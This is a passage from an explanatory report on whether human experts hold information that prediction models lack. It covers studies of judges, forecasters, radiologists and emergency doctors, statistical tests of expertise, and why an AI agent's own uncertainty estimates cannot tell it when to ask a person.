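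The other 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Averaged over all cases, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error 14 points). Their 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* also reports that 90% of judges underperformed. When the researchers replaced the algorithm, a simple scoring scheme, with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

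The worse judges had a misconduct rate 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Their habitual use of the recorded inputs accounts for only about 0.7 of those points. Most of the rest arose when they departed from those habits by acting on information the algorithm had not considered, so the extra information added noise to their decisions.

Some of the worse judges' errors are easy to recognize. They were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

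They also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the case. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The worse judges accounted for the drop, and the better ones showed no significant change. This is an example of Meehl's problem, because a vivid event made ordinary defendants look like exceptions.

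The judges had little chance to observe the defendants. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. The result therefore shows how experienced people handle a few extra written facts of uncertain meaning, which is the situation in which Iakovlev and Liang would expect context to be worth least. It doesn't show that nine people in ten know nothing that a program doesn't. A colleague who has worked with a client for ten years has had far more chance to observe that client than the judges had to observe a defendant.

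The sales forecasters knew broadly what their information meant, since promotions raise sales and lost customers lower them, but they were too optimistic. Upward adjustments helped much less than downward ones, and outside the retailer more than a third of them raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, report the same asymmetry and attribute it to a general bias towards optimism. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that banning upward adjustments would have increased the gain from 3.6 points to more than 20.

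That comparison probably overstates how much optimism hurts accuracy. Percentage error penalizes forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. A forecast of 100 units when 50 sell is off by 100%, while a forecast of 50 when 100 sell is off by only 50%. Any rule that lowers forecasts therefore looks somewhat better on this measure than it should. The number of adjustments in the wrong direction does not have this problem.

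Planners also found explanations for movements that were random. Fildes and Goodwin describe forecasters who attributed a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise, then explained why the same customers had not done so before the previous year's price rise. Planners can always find such an explanation, which gives them a reason to adjust the forecast.

Even an optimistic planner may be a good source of facts. If she says that a promotion will run in March, she is probably right. Her estimate that it will double sales is unreliable, but software could estimate the effect from earlier promotions. The agent can separate the fact from the estimate only if someone has recorded the reasons for her forecast. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said that their companies kept such records, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

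The retailer's forecasters wanted a figure that demand would seldom exceed, so that the shops would not run out. Fildes and Goodwin had scored their adjustments as predictions of likely sales, and by that measure upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. An agent that compared a manager's figures with its own could make the same mistake.

When the radiologists could see the AI program's probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them, but on average this did not make them more accurate. The program improved their accuracy when it gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. It also reduced accuracy when the radiologist, without the program, had been confident that the patient was healthy.

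Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together fit this pattern best. The radiologists gave the program's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray raises the odds of a condition from even to 3 to 1. A radiologist who sees it puts the probability at 75%. The program also reports 75%, based on the same shadow. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 1, or 90%, although the report added no new evidence.

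The radiologists gained from the clinical history, and seeing the program's output did not measurably change that gain. They failed to gain from the program because they combined its evidence badly with their own. The history may have been easier to use because radiologists combine histories with images every day. In the purchasing case, a manager who sees the agent's forecast before giving her own could make the same error, because she too knows much of the sales history.

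### How facts move into the agent's inputs

The program in the radiology experiment dates from 2019 and learned only from about 224,000 X-rays. Its inputs excluded the clinical histories for institutional reasons. Agarwal and colleagues explain that such information is hard to obtain for training because of logistics and privacy law, and someone has to edit the notes by hand to remove anything that identifies a patient.

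Institutional obstacles can be overcome. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported on a newer AI model that diagnoses more accurately by combining chest X-rays with clinical patient data. For a model like that, much of the patient's history has moved from Z, what only the person knows, into X. The 4% by which the history helped radiologists therefore does not measure what a radiologist could add to such a model. A radiologist who had seen the patient, for example, might still add something, but that would need a new measurement.

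The sales forecasters' advantage also depends on what data the software has. Planners in the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied could improve on a method that used only past sales. If the software also had the promotion calendar, the large adjustments that helped most would have less error to correct. Similarly, if a company gave the purchasing agent access to its contracts, asking the manager whether a client had signed would waste her time.

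Local facts are the easiest to add to an agent's inputs, because someone only has to write them down or connect one system to another. A microphone or camera can capture some direct observations. Tacit knowledge can be added as a column of past judgments, even if nobody ever learns the reasons for them. Intentions are the hardest to add. Past bookings may show that a traveler usually stays near the station, but she can still choose differently this time.

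New facts also keep appearing outside the records. Even if every contract is on file, the manager might be the only person who knows that a client phoned this afternoon to say it was having second thoughts.

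## How can one test whether people resolve noise that a model cannot?

A person can have information that no model could extract from an AI agent's inputs and still make worse forecasts than the model. So if a company wants to know whether its sales manager could help its purchasing agent, checking whose past forecasts came closer to actual demand can give the wrong answer.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, construct an example. With Z again standing for what only the person knows, the outcome is

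Y = X + Z + noise

X is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2, and Z anywhere from −1 to 1. The noise has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a model that has only X, the best forecast is X itself. The average squared error of that forecast is 1.33, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.33 from Z.

The expert knows both X and Z but uses them crudely. Her forecast is the number of positive values minus the number of negative ones, plus a random error with a variance of 1. Her average squared error is 2.67, twice the model's and no better than forecasting zero every time. Rescaling her forecasts to best fit the outcomes lowers the error only to 1.92.

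Her forecasts would still help the model. Since the model has X, it can remove the 1 that she added or subtracted for X, which leaves the sign of Z mixed with her random error. Adding a quarter of that remainder to the model's own forecast lowers its error from 1.33 to 1.21.

Alur and colleagues contrast her with a second expert, who uses X in the same crude way but ignores Z. The second expert's forecasts cannot help the model at all, yet their average squared error is also 2.67, so accuracy does not distinguish between the two experts.

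Agreement among experts is not a reliable guide either. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of real experiments that compared versions of web pages. They agreed strongly but were right only 48.5% of the time, and only 49.3% of the time when they were confident. They apparently shared mistaken ideas about what makes a web page effective.

### The hypothesis to test

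Alur and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the person adds nothing. Write Ŷ for the person's prediction. The null hypothesis, which the data may or may not contradict, is

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Under H₀, the person's prediction gives no information about the outcome beyond what the inputs already give. Equivalently, the mutual information I(Y; Ŷ | X) is zero.

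If H₀ is false, the person must know something that resolves part of the agent's noise, because her prediction cannot contain more information about the outcome than the knowledge it is based on. The test does not require identifying that knowledge. It also does not require choosing a model to compare her with, because every model that uses only X makes the same prediction for two cases with identical inputs.

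Even if the data do not contradict H₀, the manager may still know something useful. If she knew about the contract but always repeated last year's figure, she would look as if she knew nothing.

### Swapping predictions between matched cases

The procedure that Alur and colleagues propose, which they call ExpertTest, has four steps:

1. Choose L pairs of past cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
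2. Score the person's predictions against the outcomes, for example by counting errors.
3. In each pair, toss a coin and swap the two predictions if it lands heads. Score the swapped data in the same way. Repeat this K times, say 1,000.
4. Work out how often the swapped data score better than the real data, breaking ties at random. This fraction is, in effect, the p-value, the probability that the person would do this well by chance if H₀ were true.

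Under H₀, two predictions for identical inputs could just as well have come in the opposite order. The real data are then equivalent to one more random shuffle, so they are equally likely to take any rank among the shuffles. If they score better than nearly all of them, the person was telling apart cases that no model can distinguish.

Suppose the sales records looked identical before March and before August, and the manager correctly forecast high demand for March and low demand for August. Swapping her forecasts would create two errors. If both forecasts had been wrong, swapping them would have removed two errors. A swap doesn't change the number of errors if she made the same forecast for both months or if demand was the same in both. For yes-or-no predictions, the test therefore amounts to counting the pairs in which a swap adds errors and the pairs in which it removes them.

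For product A, if the manager always knows about the contract and forecasts accordingly, a swap changes the number of errors in about 41% of pairs, and it adds errors in 81 out of 82 of those. Two years of identical-looking months would provide twelve pairs, and a swap would change the number of errors in about five of them. Under H₀, the chance that it adds errors in all five is 1 in 32. If she is wrong about the contract 20% of the time, a swap adds errors in only 89% of the pairs where it changes the number, so the test needs more months.

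This test does not penalize a forecaster for general optimism. If she overestimates every month by 50 units, swapping two of her forecasts leaves the overestimate in both months. If the score is squared error, the result depends only on whether her higher forecasts went with higher outcomes, and by how much. The test can therefore detect knowledge in the forecasts of sales planners like those described earlier, even though their upward adjustments were often too large.

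Alur and colleagues checked the test on simulated data. With 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, it detected the crude expert's use of Z in 94% of trials at the 5% significance level. When they matched cases on both X and Z, so that she no longer had private information, it gave a false positive in 3% of trials. In another simulation, every pair had one positive and one negative outcome. With 150 such pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a person who ordered about 60% of them correctly. With 25 pairs, the person had to order about 75% correctly for the same chance of detection.

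Knowledge that rarely matters is harder to detect. For example, a neighbor who correctly reports one broken leg in a thousand evenings adds at most one informative pair to the test.

### Doctors in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors must decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. A standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine inputs: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools or has fainted with the bleeding. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

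The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need it. They counted patients as needing admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
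|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate threshold is right 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the doctors. But it sends home 27% of the patients who need a hospital, while the doctors sent home 1%. A threshold of 0 catches as many of these patients as the doctors did but is slightly less accurate. Which rule looks better depends on how much worse it is to send home a bleeding patient than to admit a healthy one.

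The result of the swap test does not depend on how one weighs the two errors against each other. A harmful swap within a pair adds one patient wrongly sent home and one wrongly admitted, and a helpful swap removes one of each.

Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. A swap increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. If the doctors had been choosing at random between identical patients, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion attempts. The evidence was also strong with 250 pairs (12 against 1), but not with 100 (5 against 1).

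So the doctors' decisions reflected something about these patients that the nine inputs leave out, and no model restricted to those inputs could have captured it. Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as an example of something a doctor might find out. They make bleeding worse, but the score ignores them and a patient's medical record may not mention them. The doctors may also have relied on tacit impressions of how ill someone looked. The test detects both kinds of knowledge equally well, so it cannot distinguish between them.

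The doctors' knowledge made only a small difference, even though the p-value is tiny. If they had chosen at random within the pairs, they would have made about 40 more errors among 2,000 patients, a difference of two percentage points. Half of those additional errors would have been patients wrongly sent home.

The score also uses only nine inputs. It converts each blood test to one of a few levels, while a doctor can read the exact value. When the researchers matched patients on the exact values, no two were identical, but among the 1,000 closest pairs a swap still hurt in 36 and helped in 6. The doctors could also read the rest of the patient's record, which a larger model could use as well, so the study measures only what doctors add to the nine inputs.

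### When no two cases match

Poorly matched pairs can produce false positives. Suppose one of two patients has slightly worse blood results, so the doctor admits only that patient and turns out to be right. If the test treats the two as identical, the doctor seems to have private information, although a model could have made the same distinction.

Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can happen:

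P(false alarm) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the chosen significance level, and ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. If the two cases in every pair are identical, ε is zero. If ε is only 0.001, a test with 100 pairs may have a false-alarm rate up to 9.5 percentage points above α. In a simulation with three continuous inputs and 500 cases, the test wrongly detected expertise every time when the researchers forced all cases into pairs. Using fewer pairs reduces this risk but makes real expertise harder to detect.

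Good matches become scarce as the number of inputs grows. The proof guarantees that the distance between paired cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of inputs. With nine inputs, halving the distance can take 512 times as many cases. An agent that reads emails may never receive two cases with identical inputs.

Other tests of independence may cope better with many inputs, but Alur and colleagues note that statisticians have proved no such test works without some assumption. ExpertTest assumes that people make similar predictions for similar inputs. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) proves that its test will detect any dependence given enough data, but only if the analyst already knows how one of the two quantities being tested varies with the inputs. That could mean having an accurate model of how a human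 forecaster makes her predictions.

### Cases that no model can tell apart

Identical inputs are a stricter requirement than a company may need. If it will only ever use models of a certain kind, it can group cases that look the same to all of those models. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, develop this idea, which they call algorithmic indistinguishability. A set of cases S is indistinguishable for a class of models if, for every model f in the class,

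|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relationship. Here α is a small tolerance and no longer a significance level. Inside such a group, the models' predictions are almost useless for telling which cases will have high outcomes. The researchers divide all the cases into such groups and check whether the person's predictions covary with the outcomes inside each one.

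The covariance also gives a measure of how much the person adds. Suppose that outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, and that an analyst fits a straight line from the person's predictions to the outcomes within a group. Alur and colleagues prove that the line's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

For product A, months with identical records form such a group, and α is zero. If the manager always knows about the contract, the covariance between her forecasts and demand is 0.2, so the gain is 0.16. If she is wrong 20% of the time, the covariance is 0.12 and the gain is 0.058. Both gains equal the variance that her answer removed in the earlier calculations, but the company can estimate them from past forecasts and outcomes without knowing anything about contracts. The result also applies to free text, such as a doctor's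 notes, if a second model can turn the text into calibrated predictions.

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Their class consisted of eight leading models from a public competition. Five radiologists supplied the reference diagnosis by majority vote. Over all 500 X-rays, three other radiologists did about as well as the models.

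All eight models gave a positive diagnosis for the same 148 patients, so their answers did not separate those who had the condition from those who did not. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly called 18 of the 42 negative but missed 17 of the 106. She was right about 107 patients and the models about 106, so accuracy again shows almost no difference. Yet her answers were informative, because 79% of the patients she called positive had the condition, compared with 49% of those she called negative. The other two radiologists' answers were also informative, but less so.

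The results were similar for two other lung conditions, but there were too few data to be sure about two more. Some of the advantage may reflect habits that radiologists share, since the reference diagnosis came from radiologists reading the same images.

A class of eight fixed models is small, and a better model might make the radiologists unnecessary. To test people against a larger class, Alur and colleagues used a study in which volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The class contained all decision trees with up to five yes-or-no questions in a row about 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. The researchers combined such trees into one predictor that no tree in the class could much improve, then grouped photographs with similar predictions.

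The combined predictor was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of volunteers was right 67.3% of the time. Even so, the volunteers' guesses helped predict success within all three resulting groups. This was true even of volunteers who had seen no examples beforehand.

The same approach helps with the emergency-room patients. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of them by the nine inputs and got 669 groups of identical patients, most with only a few members. Testing each group separately at the 5% level would be expected to produce about 33 false alarms. When the researchers instead grouped patients whom no decision tree with up to three questions in a row could tell apart, they got seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still added information beyond any such tree. A hospital can use these seven groups to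 see for which kinds of patient a doctor's opinion helps most, although it learns only what doctors add to small trees.

### Missing information and missed information

The radiologists had only the X-rays, which the eight models also had, so whatever the radiologists noticed was in the models' inputs and the models failed to use it. The radiologists therefore reduced epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty.

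A better model could learn to see what the radiologists saw, but it could not learn what the sales manager knows about the contract. Testing people against a limited class of models does not show which kind of advantage people have. For example, the escape-room volunteers saw whole photographs, so they may have noticed something that the 33 features omit, or they may have combined those features in a way that the trees could not.

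Exact matching shows whether the agent is using its records badly or the person knows something outside them, because no model can distinguish identical inputs. Where exact matches are too rare, an experimenter can control what people see. If a colleague who sees only the agent's sales records can still improve its forecasts, the agent is using its records badly. If the colleague can't but the manager can, and the manager loses her advantage when she is limited to the records, she has been drawing on something outside them. Agarwal and colleagues used this kind of design when they showed the patient's history to some radiologists but not others.

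People can also withhold information from a model on purpose. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child-protection agency that gave its algorithm only a family's history and left current concerns to its workers. A test there might well show that the workers know more than the algorithm.

### When decisions affect the outcomes

All of these tests assume that the person's prediction does not influence the outcome, but in the emergency room it may have. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit. A specialist then operates on the admitted patient, who therefore counts as having needed admission. The other patient would have had the same operation in the hospital but recovers at home, and so counts as not having needed admission. The doctor appears to have chosen correctly, even though the choice was random.

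Alur and colleagues think that the problem is much smaller here than in many settings, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides whether to operate, and because the researchers could see which discharged patients returned to the same hospital system. But a patient who went elsewhere would count as correctly sent home. Some of the 42 pairs that favored the doctors could have arisen in these ways.

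The problem is worse when the decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, who learn about students in meetings and then choose whom to help. If the students they help do better than others with the same records, the advisers may have known whom to choose, or the help may have worked. The study therefore treats a positive result as necessary but not sufficient for showing expertise.

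Sometimes the outcome is missing. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, nor does a court learn what a detained defendant would have done. If the bank tests its loan officers only on the applicants they approved, every prediction in the data is the same, so swapping predictions between applicants changes nothing.

The purchasing agent could run into both problems. If the manager says "low" and the agent orders little stock, the shelves may be empty by the middle of the month. The records will show low sales even if many customers wanted the product, and her forecast will look correct. To test her fairly, the company could have her write down a forecast every month and let the agent order without seeing it in randomly chosen months. The company would also have to record the customer orders it could not fill. The agent could later use these records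 to learn when her answers are worth asking for.

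## Why can an agent's own uncertainty not tell it whether to ask?

Most agents have no record of how people would have answered their questions. They have their inputs, past outcomes and their own predictions, so designers usually use the agent's uncertainty to decide when it should ask. The common rule of asking only about epistemic uncertainty is good advice for one important class of cases.

### When the person only adds another opinion

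Suppose 100 people read the same two sentences, and half of them think the first implies the second. Asking a 101st person would leave readers about evenly split, so, as with the coarse thumbnails, one more label would not resolve the disagreement. If only three people had read the sentences, we would learn much more from a fourth label about how readers in general divide.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, turns this reasoning into a rule for allocating experts' time. An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of other programs in place of human experts. Because experts often disagree, Lail has the judge predict how a pool of experts would split. Lail counts disagreement within the pool as aleatoric uncertainty, and the judge's uncertainty about how the pool would split as epistemic.

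The method counts the judge's prediction as λ expert labels and adds the n real labels already collected for the item. Suppose the judge predicts an even split between two verdicts for each of two items, and λ is 5. One item has no real labels yet, and the other has ten, evenly divided. The predicted split has an entropy of 1 bit for both items, so they rank equally by total uncertainty. But the expected drop in squared error from one more label is proportional to 1/(λ + n + 1)², which makes it about seven times as large for the item with no labels.

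Lail tested several rules on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people. Each pair started with between zero and ten of these labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the pairs to receive more. The error for a pair is the sum of the gaps between the estimated and true shares of each label. For example, an estimate of 60%, 40% and 0% when the truth is 50%, 30% and 20% has an error of 0.4.

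| Rule for choosing pairs | Total error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

The epistemic rule removed 83% more error than the rule based on total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked almost as well. The judge's predictions were about equally reliable for every pair, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail compared seven rules, and the epistemic score planned as the main test removed 12.7 units of error, an advantage that could have been due to chance. The result is decent evidence for adding labels where few exist, but much weaker evidence that a judge can detect where its own predictions are unreliable.

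A second experiment supports that stronger claim, though only in an artificial setting. A language model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how they would land. Lail's method, which also accounted for how informative each description was, produced epistemic estimates that had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the model's actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. As the method used more rolls, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.05, while the aleatoric estimate stayed close to its true value.

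Lail's advice depends on the experts being interchangeable, meaning that each label is a random draw from one pool of people who have read the same item. Once the agent knows what share of the pool would choose each label, seeing one expert's label doesn't help it predict the next. The people who labeled the sentence pairs fit this assumption well.

The members of a sales team may not be interchangeable. Suppose that nine colleagues know only the sales records and guess at demand for product A, while the manager knows whether the client has signed. Their ten forecasts will usually divide fairly evenly, but the manager's forecast matches demand in nine out of ten months, whereas a random draw from an evenly divided pool would match in half. Her answer alone therefore removes 64% of the variance. A method that treats the ten people as interchangeable would miss this and class the split as real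 disagreement, which no further label could reduce.

### A product that nobody can predict

The company also sells product B. Its sales records look just like those of product A, and the agent again gives high demand a probability of 0.5. Demand for product B depends on whether a client wins a permit in a public lottery, which is drawn after the company must place its order. The client has a 0.5 chance of winning. Demand is high with probability 0.9 if the client wins and 0.1 if it loses. Anyone who knew the result in advance could remove as much noise as the manager removes for product A, but nobody knows it before the draw, so the manager could only guess at demand for product B.

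The agent should therefore ask her about product A but not about product B, though it cannot work this out from any measure of its own uncertainty.

To prove this, let D be the past inputs and outcomes for a product, x the current state of the records, and r any random numbers that the agent uses in training or in answering. Whatever the agent computes about its own uncertainty is some function u(D, x, r). The function could be a probability, an entropy, the disagreement among several models, or a confidence that the agent states in words. For both products, the probability of high demand given the records is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the records themselves follow the same distribution. So the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is the same:

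p_A(x, y) = p_B(x, y)

The agent's data are draws from this distribution, so D, x, r and therefore u have the same distribution for both products. A trigger based on u then fires with the same probability q for products A and B.

Since asking is right for A and wrong for B, the agent makes the right choice with probability q for one and 1 − q for the other. The average is one half whatever q is, so the trigger does no better on these two products than a coin toss. This is true however much data the agent has. After ten thousand months, it would be very sure of the 0.5 for both products but would still not know which one to ask about.

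The products differ in how the outcome Y relates to the manager's knowledge Z. The mutual information I(Y; Z | x) is 0.53 bits for product A and zero for product B. A data set of inputs and outcomes contains no values of Z, so very different relationships among X, Y and Z can produce identical data on X and Y.

An agent that sees the products' names could adopt a rule of asking only about A, but nothing in its data would support that choice. If the manager instead knew what drives demand for B, and demand for A depended on the lottery, the agent's records would look the same, but its rule would be wrong about both products.

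If someone told the agent that sales managers know about contracts and that nobody knows the result of a lottery before the draw, it would know whether to ask. But it cannot work out what people know from how uncertain it is about demand. Chatbots face the same difficulty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that users can usually clarify what they want a chatbot to do, but may not know other information that is missing from their request.

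### Could a different definition or richer data help?

The manager's answer would reduce the uncertainty about product A, so the framework in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* permits calling it epistemic. In that framework, the new data that reduce uncertainty need not be of the same kind as the quantity the agent is predicting. But as before, the label does not help the agent decide whether to ask, because the agent would already have to know what the manager can tell it.

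The usual formula for epistemic uncertainty does not give the agent that knowledge. It measures how much the agent should expect to learn about its own model from one more observed outcome, and it would learn almost nothing about either product from another month of sales.

A more promising idea is to collect outcomes in pairs. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) considers a program that gives heads a probability of 50%. The coin may be fair, or the program may be unable to tell apart two kinds of coin with opposite biases. Tossing each coin twice can distinguish these cases, which a single toss of each coin can't do without further assumptions. If half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the two tosses agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for fair coins.

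Johnson and colleagues therefore train a model to predict pairs of responses and let it see the first while it predicts the second. A well-calibrated model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from peeking. If the first response changes its prediction of the second, it was missing something. The size of the change gives the variance of the true probability around the model's estimate:

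V = P(heads) × [P(second heads | first heads) − P(heads)]

For the biased coins, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16.

Suppose the purchasing agent can observe demand for product A separately in two regions. In each region, demand is high with probability 0.9 if the client has signed and 0.1 if not, independently of the other region. The same calculation gives 0.16, exactly the part of the variance that the manager can resolve. The agent would learn from sales figures alone that some hidden fact affects demand, and by how much.

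Product B gives 0.16 as well, because the lottery result also affects both regions. The agent can detect a hidden common cause from paired outcomes, but it can't tell from them whether anybody knows about that cause before the order goes out. Paired outcomes could still help the agent rule out some questions. If demand in one region did not help predict demand in the other, the agent would have little reason to ask the manager for a fact that affects both in the same direction.

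### Three triggers on three products

The agent's uncertainty about Product C is plain ignorance. The product's records determine demand completely, but the agent has loaded only the last few months of them. Two models fit those months equally well, but one predicts high demand next month and the other predicts low demand. The agent should find out which model is right by reading the rest of the records, which are in an archive it can access, instead of asking the manager.

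The agent's total uncertainty is 1 bit for each of the three products. It is all aleatoric for A and B, and all epistemic for C.

| The agent asks when this is high | Product A: the manager knows | Product B: nobody knows | Product C: the archive would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | Does not ask, and misses useful news | Does not ask, correctly | Asks, and wastes her time |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Asks, correctly | Asks, and wastes her time | Does not ask, correctly |
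| Total uncertainty | Asks, correctly | Asks, and wastes her time | Asks, and wastes her time |

The epistemic trigger is wrong about product C only because the agent has another way to learn. When people are the only source of examples, as they are for Lail's judge, ignorance is a good reason to ask them. Whether the trigger fires also depends on how the designer defines epistemic uncertainty. If it is measured by disagreement between models, product C has as much of it as possible. Other researchers measure it by how many models remain plausible. Kirchhof and colleagues show that by this measure, a program left with two opposite models has almost none, because it has ruled out all the others. A trigger that used this measure would not fire for product C.

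The aleatoric trigger gets two of the three products right, even though many people describe aleatoric uncertainty as a reason not to ask. The trigger has a sound basis, because aleatoric uncertainty is the most that a person's knowledge can remove. Some researchers recommend something like it. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) suggests getting more evidence or a better model when epistemic uncertainty is high. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, it suggests human review, declining to answer or making a prediction that allows for the ambiguity. Lail would send people the opposite cases.

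Which recommendation works better depends on how often a human has the missing information. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) classes the ambiguity of a question like "Who won the championship in 2024?" as aleatoric, and looks for such ambiguity so that a language model can ask for clarification. The person who typed the question nearly always knows which championship they meant, so almost every such case is like product A, and asking when aleatoric uncertainty is high works well. In a company where only one noisy product in ten is like A and the rest are like B, the same rule would waste nine out of ten questions. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because A and B have the same score, and any threshold that excluded B would also exclude A.

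Combining the scores does not solve the problem. A designer might have the agent ask only if aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low. This rule still depends only on the agent's data and its own random numbers, so the agent asks equally often for A and for B. A better rule has to weigh what the particular person is likely to know against the burden of asking her.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

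The table assumes that the agent measures both kinds of uncertainty correctly. In practice, the agent has to estimate them, and the two estimates often rise and fall together.

The best-known evidence is the test mentioned earlier, from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024). The paper rebuilt nineteen methods for measuring uncertainty and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Twelve of the methods split uncertainty into two parts, and the paper reports rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between those parts. On a smaller image collection, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

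A correlation that strong removes the difference between the triggers. If two scores rank every case in the same order, the top tenth by one is also the top tenth by the other. Both triggers then behave like the one based on total uncertainty, and the agent asks about A, B and C alike.

Some correlation is expected because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so a program trained on it will also know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a score that measures how far an image lies from the training data and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. So they blame the formulas for the rest of the correlation.

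Later results are less discouraging. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), which Mucsányi co-authored, tested seventeen methods on problems with known correct answers. The researchers took the inputs from 13 real data tables and generated the outcomes from known functions with known noise. For most methods, the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had a correlation between 0.33 and 0.57, although for one method it was 1.00. The true quantities had an average correlation of 0.42, with epistemic uncertainty defined as the spread among the functions that the data leave plausible. Under this definition, most methods' estimates were only slightly more correlated than the true quantities, or even slightly less.

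The excess was larger when the researchers also counted a predictor's own systematic errors as epistemic uncertainty. Low correlation did not guarantee accurate estimates. The epistemic estimates had rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.69 with the true values, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates. Wizgall and colleagues studied numerical predictions from tables, which is close to what the purchasing agent does, so the agent's estimates may be more useful than the ImageNet results suggest. The finding may not carry over to language models.

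With language models, a common way to estimate aleatoric uncertainty is to vary the wording of a question and see how much the answers change. *From Answers to Interpretations* objects that the answers also vary when the model doesn't know the subject, so the estimate includes the model's ignorance. It proposes measuring how many ways the question can be interpreted instead of how much the answers vary.

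Asking a model how confident it is may be worse. In Lail's dice experiment, the model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die and close to zero when it said only that the die was weighted, though its predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases. When the description almost revealed the probabilities, the predictions were nearly perfect, but the stated confidence averaged only 15.

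Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Tomov and others that a program's predicted probabilities cannot by themselves show how much of its uncertainty is of each kind, because different mixtures can lead to the same best prediction. They instead train separate parts of a model to make the two estimates. One part learns to predict the model's errors, and the other learns from how much human annotators disagreed. In their training runs, the correlation between the estimates fell to about zero, compared with more than 0.7 for the standard methods. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) likewise found that two such estimates picked out different parts of a model's reasoning for correction.

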